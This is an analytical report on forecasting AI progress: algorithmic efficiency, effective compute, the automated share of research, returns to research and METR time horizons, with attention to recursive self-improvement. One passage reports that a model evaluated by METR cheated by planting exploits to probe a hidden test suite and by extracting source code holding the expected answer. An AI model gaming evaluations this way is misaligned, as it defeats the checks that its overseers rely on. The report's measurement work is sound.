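| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, by benchmark scores | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

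Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. The lower two cover pre-training, while MIRI's figure includes gains from post-training. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leading model's outputs. Takeoff models need the gain at the frontier, which is how much more compute the leading developer would have needed with older methods. A large catch-up rate is better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread to developers with smaller budgets than of gains at the frontier.

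The two rates also differ in whether they can be observed. Catch-up can be measured from released models, although errors in the compute estimates can distort the result (before Scher corrected some of these, his method gave rates as high as 200-fold). The frontier rate is counterfactual, because it depends on a large training run with outdated methods that nobody carried out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes a catch-up forecast that can be checked against later models, and no similar check exists for the frontier rate. A DeepSeek model released in September 2025 scored 65.9 on the index after training with 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3×10^23. Checking these predictions requires the index to keep the same benchmarks, and Scher expected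 its contents to change.

Forecasters who need a single rate of algorithmic progress still have to choose one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author had worked on the 2024 study, puts overall progress at about 10-fold per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses 5-fold. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR forecast, lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties behind AI timelines.

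### Which methods set the unit

Modellers have defined the unit of effective compute in different ways. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model expresses effective compute in the FLOP of a reference year, so a value of 10^30 means that the AI is as good as one trained with 10^30 FLOP and that year's algorithms. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute is the amount of compute developers would need to match the best models of a given date using the present-day training process. This is less than the compute actually used if the date is in the past, and more if it is in the future.

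If S did not depend on scale, the choice of unit would change effective compute only by a constant factor. When S depends on scale, the choice also changes the growth rate. In the example above, a developer who increases a Transformer's budget from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP increases effective compute a million-fold in Transformer FLOP, but about 200-million-fold in LSTM FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues give a starker example, a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% per year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Rapid progress relative to an old algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee progress relative to current ones.

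A forecast can be wrong if it measures the training requirement against one year's methods and the growth in software efficiency against another's. Cotra stated her training requirement in terms of 2020 methods. If a modeller combines it with a growth rate measured against 2012 methods, the rate may overstate progress and make the forecast date too early. The date could also be too late, since progress after 2020 may have been faster than before.

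Effective compute is undefined (or, informally, infinite) when no amount of compute would let the older method match the newer one. This happens if the older method stops improving at a level of performance that the newer one exceeds. A new kind of AI that today's methods cannot reproduce at any scale would cause this problem for every definition of effective compute based on those methods.

One could instead treat E as a name for capability in general, since the AI Futures Model already uses effective compute as its main measure of how good AI is. That removes the imaginary training runs, but it also loosens the first of Romer's links. E = C × S implies that a tenfold increase in C increases E tenfold, and capability has no unit for checking this.

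### What one number has to cover

Some models also use S for the efficiency of running AI. In Kwa's forecast, S represents the efficiency of both training and running a model, and he explicitly assumes that the two improve at the same rate. The assumption introduces little error in his model because he treats human labour as the bottleneck. It matters more in a model where greater running efficiency lets developers run more AI researchers, who then speed up progress.

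The evidence suggests that the efficiency of training and the efficiency of running models improve at different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold per year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to algorithms. The paper's own estimates for training are several times higher. It also compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it after training with about a tenth of the compute. But the newer model cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens before answering.

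Reasoning models like this one raise a further difficulty because their performance depends on how long they run. A comment under Scher's post gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 50 on the index with reasoning turned on and 41 with it off. If performance determines effective compute, the same trained model has two values of E. Scher used the setting with the most reasoning for each model, so some of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from using more compute per answer. He considered this acceptable for studying dangerous capabilities because a single answer is usually cheap. Shah replied that the cost matters for economically useful tasks.

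If C includes only pre-training compute, a developer who uses more compute for reinforcement learning appears to have better software. Including that compute in C would fix this, but developers publish too little about it for anyone to establish a trend. Epoch AI lists a few partial estimates. In one, the arrival of reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. Anthropic has given what it calls an informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain from post-training.

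Better training data may account for more of S than better algorithms do. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10-fold per year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the modest differences in their design. Companies have meanwhile spent billions of dollars on data. Better data reduces the compute needed for a given performance, so it belongs in S by definition. But the gains from spending on data need not follow the same rule as the gains from research on algorithms. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which is one reason Lifland's own forecast is later than the model's.

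The product C × S fails most clearly with distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 30-fold gain in S. The formula then implies that a developer could apply the same technique to the largest budget and gain another factor of 30 in effective compute, but no more capable teacher exists at the frontier. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. Scher kept them because copying from better models is part of how developers catch up. Both choices suit their studies' questions, but a formula for progress at the frontier requires excluding distilled models.

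### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The capability scores that Ho and colleagues built to estimate S might themselves be a better thing for a forecast to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies their method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

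The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50%. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all known scores. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

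Calculating the index requires no hypothetical training run or estimate of compute, and the code is public, so others can repeat the procedure. By this report's standard, the index is therefore measured, unlike frontier software efficiency. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. On the original scale, where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, the yearly gain at the frontier rose from about 0.35 to 0.69 around April 2024. The test used to detect such accelerations is not very reliable, though. In simulations where progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

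The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, and a different convention would give different numbers that fit equally well. Differences between models are meaningful, but it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another. The index therefore cannot replace E directly in E = C × S. The earlier formula for capability implies that it corresponds to the logarithm of effective compute:

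E = e^(capability/k)

where the constant b has become part of S. This conversion brings back the uncertain k. The frontier gained about 0.55 units of capability per year over the whole period. With the average k of 0.168, effective compute grew about 26-fold per year. With the k from Llama 2 it grew about 16-fold, and with the one from Llama 3.1 about 98-fold.

A single score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's show the opposite pattern. Coding presumably matters more than identifying places in photographs for a forecast of automated AI research, but their weights in the index depend on which benchmarks are available. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards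 mathematics and reasoning and covers little paid work.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that combining benchmarks has had great empirical success, but warns that many benchmarks are quickly saturating, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. Combining old tests with new ones delays this problem only if researchers keep producing harder tests. New tests are also the hardest to place on the scale, because researchers cannot tell how difficult a test is when every model scores close to zero.

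A timeline model built on the index would still need a threshold for each milestone and a rule for how research effort raises the score, neither of which the index provides. The rule would have to separate the effect of research from that of larger training runs, and the current method for separating them relies on the same twelve Llama models.

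## The share of research automated and the returns to research

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model contains a rule for how research effort improves software. He took the rule from growth economics, along with three quantities that Cotra's forecast had not used: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how much progress extra research produces, and how easily one input can replace another.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute at a given level of automation. The model uses the results to calculate how much capital, compute and automation the next period starts with.

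### Listing and weighting tasks

If i numbers the tasks in a research project, the share that AI can do is

f = sum of (w_i × a_i)

where a_i is 1 if AI can do task i and 0 if it cannot. The weights w_i add up to 1. With Davidson's weights, the tasks' economic value in 2020, the median time for AI to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them was 3.6 years in a Monte Carlo run of his model.

Other weights can give a very different share. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on a project and writes 10,000 lines of code. The team spends 30 hours writing 8,000 lines of routine code, 30 hours writing 2,000 lines of difficult code, and 40 hours planning experiments and studying the results. If AI takes over the routine code, the work is 80% automated by lines of code but 30% automated by hours. If junior staff at $100 an hour wrote the routine code and senior staff at $200 an hour do everything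 else, the work is 18% automated by cost. The share by value could be different again, because one well-chosen experiment may be worth more than the rest of the week's work.

The share of research automated also depends on how someone lists the tasks. If "write and debug a training script" is one task, an AI that can write the script but not debug it has automated no tasks. If the list has separate entries for writing and debugging, the same AI has automated one.

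For a model of research speed, hours are the natural weight. Thomas Kwa's simpler timelines model for METR assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, while people still do all the others. Research then runs faster by a factor of

speedup = 1/(1−f)

When f is 0.3, the team in the example still has 70 of its 100 hours of work to do, so the speedup is about 1.4. When f is 0.8, the speedup is 5.

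These must be the hours that the tasks took before automation, because a time sheet from afterwards would show no human hours for the routine code. The list of tasks also has to stay fixed. When code becomes easy to produce, people request programs that nobody would have written by hand, and adding these programs to the list raises f without saving any of the original 100 hours.

Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026 and called his parameter values educated guesses. He suggested that researchers could measure f by collecting transcripts of real work with coding agents and judging how difficult each task was and whether the AI succeeded. They could also run randomized trials of how much AI speeds people up, or survey employees at AI companies. But trials and surveys give a speedup, and the modeller then has to calculate f as 1 − 1/speedup. A share calculated this way is defined only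 inside the model and cannot test the formula that produced it. The transcripts would provide an independent measurement.

A forecast also requires an assumption about how f rises as AI improves. Kwa uses an S-shaped curve and assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much software efficiency. He lists this link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of his two key uncertainties. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but by default it levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa considers the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, and his own curve approaches 100% without reaching it. Historical data are of little use for choosing between the curves, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

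### What companies publish

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which credits Claude, the company's AI, with more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was under 5% before the preview release of the coding agent Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

The share of code Claude writes would equal f in a model only if coding were all of research, every line took the same effort, and Claude's code replaced code that people would otherwise have written. Anthropic's other figures are evidence against the last condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the company's report that the number of lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If people wrote 20% of the new total, each engineer was writing about 1.6 times as many lines per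 day as were merged per engineer in 2024. Much of Claude's code was therefore code that people would not otherwise have written.

Google's figures measure something different from Anthropic's, so the two shouldn't be plotted on the same chart. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30% and described it as code for which people had accepted AI suggestions. An engineer who accepts a suggestion has usually decided what to write and may have typed half of it, so the share can rise a lot before AI takes over any whole task.

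In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers all of its AI research and development. The share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This share is a closer proxy for f than a count of code, but it could be too high, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and using the share as f would count that time as saved. It could also be too low, because Claude can save many hours on work that it does not lead. To serve as f, the index would need to weight each piece of work by the hours it used to take and count only the hours that people no longer spend. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Outside raters could test these on a sample of the work, but none have done so yet.

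| Figure | Share | Speedup if the share were f |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code, May 2026 | 80% | 5× |
| Anthropic, research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | 1.35× |
| Google, new code, April 2025 | over 30% | 1.4× |
| Kwa's guess, January 2026 | 25% to 50% | 1.3× to 2× |

All of these shares describe what AI is doing, or what a forecaster thinks it is doing, whereas Davidson's variable describes what AI could readily do. The two can differ for years if companies are slow to adopt AI or regulators restrict its use.

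### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. To define r, modellers add an exponent to the Jones law:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−b) × R^λ

As before, b reflects how much harder ideas become to find. The new exponent λ accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel, and θ is a constant. The returns to research are r = λ/b.

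Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling S lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, R is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−b). Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Nobody can observe b or λ directly, but r follows from past data if S has grown at a steady rate, because the growth of R must then have exactly offset the rising difficulty:

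r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes estimates for five kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The other four estimates each use a single average growth rate for the software, with the number of authors publishing in the field as the measure of research effort. The intervals come from the underlying paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

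| Field | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers excludes values below 1. The corresponding estimates for the whole US economy are 0.25 and 0.32, so software research appears to have unusually high returns.

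These numbers may not describe the r in the equation. The vision data measure how efficiently researchers can train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a program needs to learn. The equation requires a measure of how efficiently a developer can run AI researchers. Epoch AI acknowledges the mismatch and warns that the threshold of 1 does not always have its usual meaning for these fields.

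Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's central estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it by judgement. They arrived at a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In their simulations, once AI has automated AI research, it has about a 60% chance of achieving more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of achieving more than ten. These probabilities depend on a parameter whose range extends well to both sides of the threshold.

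### From software efficiency to the exponent

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, a mistake in the growth of S changes r in the same proportion. The estimate for language models by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, makes it possible to see how much this matters. They took OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers between 2022 and 2025, which grew at continuous rates of 1.3 and 0.85 per year, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight:

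growth of R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold per year, and r is above 1 only if software efficiency grew faster than that. Some published rates of software efficiency growth are higher than this, and others are lower.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.64 |
| 3× (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 0.95 |
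| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 |
| 10× (*The least understood driver of AI progress*) | 2.0 |

Ho and Whitfill used the threefold rate. The table is only illustrative, because some of the rates cover earlier years than the spending data, but it shows that the choice of rate alone can determine whether progress is predicted to speed up or slow down. Underestimating how fast compute grew inflates the growth of S. If the same data are used to measure research effort, it also makes the growth of R too small, and both errors raise r.

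OpenAI's payroll is an incomplete measure of research input because it omits work at universities and other companies whose ideas OpenAI's researchers use. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly, in which case including it would raise r. They also tried measuring input by counting published papers on language processing, which gave a central estimate of r above 1. But that count omits computer vision research, which inspired a component of today's language models.

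The assumption of steady growth is another source of error. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that simply dividing the growth rates probably overstates the returns in computer chess substantially, and chess is the only field with data detailed enough to check. For language models, the arrival of reasoning models may have ended any steady growth there was.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a smaller project, is a better example of how to measure returns. Volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, so training time measures the output directly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work. The hours are uncertain, and most of them went into ideas that failed. Larger companies could keep better records of both hours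 and output, although a result for a small model might not hold for a large one.

### Researchers and computers as substitutes

The calculation above doesn't account for whether there is enough compute for experiments as AI labour grows. How much a shortage of compute would limit research depends on ρ in the constant-elasticity formula, (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is labour and α is the weight on compute. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will use σ% more compute per worker. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

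Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort grows by | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 0.87 (the AI Futures Model's median) | 13× | 88× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

The same formula can describe how tasks combine within a project, which affects how much a given automated share speeds up the work. Kwa's 1/(1−f) assumes that no task can make up for another. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between coding tasks, with ρ at −2. If AI has unlimited capacity for the tasks it can do, the coding speedup becomes 1/(1−f)^1.5. Automating half of the tasks then multiplies coding labour by 2.8 instead of 2.

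Few studies have directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) infers it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so the paper examines how much the companies increased their compute per employee. Its estimate from 27 yearly observations is σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

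They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Under the new assumption, progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the leading model, and each of these became more expensive. With the same 27 observations, they estimated σ at −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

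Whether software alone could produce an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−α), because compute, whose share of research effort is α, does not grow. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, a constant team of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

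Their data cannot settle the matter. They had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant. The second regression therefore estimates how labour substitutes for an input that never varies in the data. The ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

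Even the intermediate case, with σ equal to 1, changes the conclusion about language models. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute has two-thirds of the weight, the effective returns are a third of r. All four values in the table of yearly gains then fall below 1, and software efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold per year to reach the threshold.

A company could measure σ directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version in which AI labour replaces the additional staff. It would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until a company runs such an experiment, we have only two incompatible estimates of σ, although its counterfactual definition is clear.

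### The strength of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to do without a full description of how people, AI and compute combine. It asks whether progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that software efficiency would grow at an increasing rate even if compute and staff stayed fixed. This requires

r × u × c > 1

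Here c is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The remaining factor, u, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point.

Cunningham and his co-authors set r to 1 because they take both software efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores. They had almost no evidence for u, so they calculated the value it would need for the condition to hold, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

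They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, the gain over the same period would have had to be almost twelvefold.

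The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would halve the loop's strength to 0.28. But the estimate of r could be too low. If software efficiency grew tenfold per year, as in one estimate the paper lists, and research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1. With the fourfold gain, the loop's strength would then be about 1.2, above the threshold. The finding that progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the threefold growth rate for software efficiency as well as on the survey. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the paper expects the effect of each additional point to be rising.

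Researchers can also estimate u from spending. If a company minimizes its costs, the share of its research budget spent on running AI should equal the percentage by which research effort rises when the company runs 1% more AI. u is that share multiplied by a factor for the value of better AI relative to more AI. The paper derives a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough.

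No company publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but this implies only that the fraction started at 1% or less. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days, but calculating a share would also require knowing how much the company spends on salaries and experiments.

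In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and identify the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The paper proposes a randomized trial to measure how additional capability affects productivity. A company could assign some researchers the newest model and others its predecessor, then compare how much they accomplish. If the models were one index point apart, the result would be a direct estimate of u, which could be compared with the 15%.

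## Time horizon as a stand-in for required compute

To predict a date, a forecaster needs to measure the feedback loop and also know how much effective compute it takes to automate the work. Until 2025, the available figures for this compute came from the human brain or a staff poll. In March 2025, METR published a series of measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the AI Futures Project now derives its training compute requirement from them.

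### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a suite of software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. AI usually succeeds at tasks that take people a minute and fails more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/s). If h is 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours when s is 1 and about 38 minutes when s is 0.5. These horizons measure how long a person would take, and the AI may finish much sooner. Time horizon also differs from Cotra's effective horizon H, which concerned how long it takes to get feedback during training.

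METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so the time horizon is measured within the range of its tasks. The human times are less uniform than they look. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that they come from people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, and an AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks gets a 50% horizon of less than an hour. Lifland replied that in practice few of METR's testers failed. Kokotajlo adds that METR seems to have used more skilled people for the longer tasks. If so, an hour at the long end represents more ability than an hour at the short end.

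### Where the measurement ends

The suite has few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one curve-fitting mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

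An invented example shows why the fit becomes fragile. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks. The logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 26 hours, well beyond the longest task. Suppose a better model succeeds at 99% of the one-hour tasks and the same 60% of the ten-hour tasks. Its curve is steeper and reaches 50% at about 12.5 hours. Kokotajlo noted that a model's time horizon can fall when it improves in this way, although he guessed that this makes little difference in practice.

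METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", and treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

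METR has since extended the series. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), which summarizes the magazine's account of the update, METR added open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Performance kept improving exponentially where a computer can check the answer, but was weaker on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The longer tasks allow the series to measure longer time horizons, but the human times for these tasks are also estimates until someone times people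 on them.

A time horizon is at best a proxy for how much of a company's coding AI can take over, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, as the writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared time horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the METR chart badly misleads people about current abilities. Part of the gap could come from his METR figures, which are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements.

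### From dates to effective compute

The AI Futures forecasters could simply have continued METR's line into future years. Lifland gave two reasons for not doing so. Companies cannot keep increasing their compute and research staff at present rates, which would slow progress, while help from AI could speed it up. The forecasters therefore relate the time horizon to effective compute. One of the model's developers outlines the procedure in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

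1. Take the trend in the time horizons of past models by release date. The model uses 80% horizons.
2. Simulate a history in which people do all the research without help from AI. This gives a level of effective compute for every date, and turns the trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
3. Extrapolate that trend until the horizon reaches the length that an Automated Coder is supposed to need.
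4. Read off the effective compute at that point, which becomes the training requirement.

The first step uses measured values within the range that METR's tasks cover. The second step relies on a counterfactual, because no leading AI company has kept AI out of its research in recent years. Researchers also haven't measured the effective compute of each released model, so those values come from the simulation. This matters little for the years before 2025, when AI did hardly any research, but it matters more for the newest models, where the extrapolation starts.

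Whitfill and colleagues also treat time horizon as a function of effective compute, but they derive the shape of the function from past growth. They assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits research, so software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. They also assume that companies increase training and experiment compute in proportion. It follows that

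growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. γ must then have been constant, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, whether the increase is from one hour to two or from one year to two.

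To test this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same while compute varies. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, although the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the evidence decisive. They measured time horizons directly only for the Llama models, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores. The assumption of steady growth has also weakened, since Kokotajlo puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. Unless compute growth sped up to match, γ has not been constant.

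If the formula holds, slower growth in compute would delay long horizons by years. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. AI systems that do research, which the model leaves out, could change the result much more.

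### How much easier each doubling gets

With a constant γ, the time horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite, whereas in the AI Futures Model it can. That model's "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, is the ratio between the orders of magnitude of effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon and those needed for the doubling before. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude, as in the formula of Whitfill and colleagues. If d is 0.9, the second doubling takes 90% as many as the first, the third 81%, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only 10 times as many orders of magnitude as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. Lifland gives about 90% probability to values of d below 1.

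Kokotajlo defends such values by arguing from what a time horizon means. On what he considers the natural reading, an AI has a horizon of X if you are better off using the AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and hiring a person for tasks much longer than X. He expects AI to eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have no finite horizon, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential trend never does. The change might be a sudden jump, but because nobody knows when it would happen, he thinks the probability that it has already happened should rise fairly smoothly over time.

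The conclusion follows from his reading, but METR defines its number differently. An AI could be better than any person at projects that take decades and still fail at more than half of them, which would make its 50% horizon on METR's curve finite. Lifland avoids this by assuming that a person with unlimited time always finishes the task, and by counting an AI as successful only if it works at least as efficiently as a person. He also expects a value below 1 for a separate reason. He argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas an AI that can handle a 100-year task already has nearly everything it needs for a 500-year one.

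Kwa, whose METR forecast does not use time horizons, objects that the concept is underdefined for tasks that take years. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the same amount of feedback from a manager, or that it can do the person's job with less feedback. Longer projects have more details and more interactions among them, so extending the curve does not show which ability it represents. The AI Futures Project has written a definition for a hypothetical extension of METR's task suite, but nobody can time people on century-long tasks.

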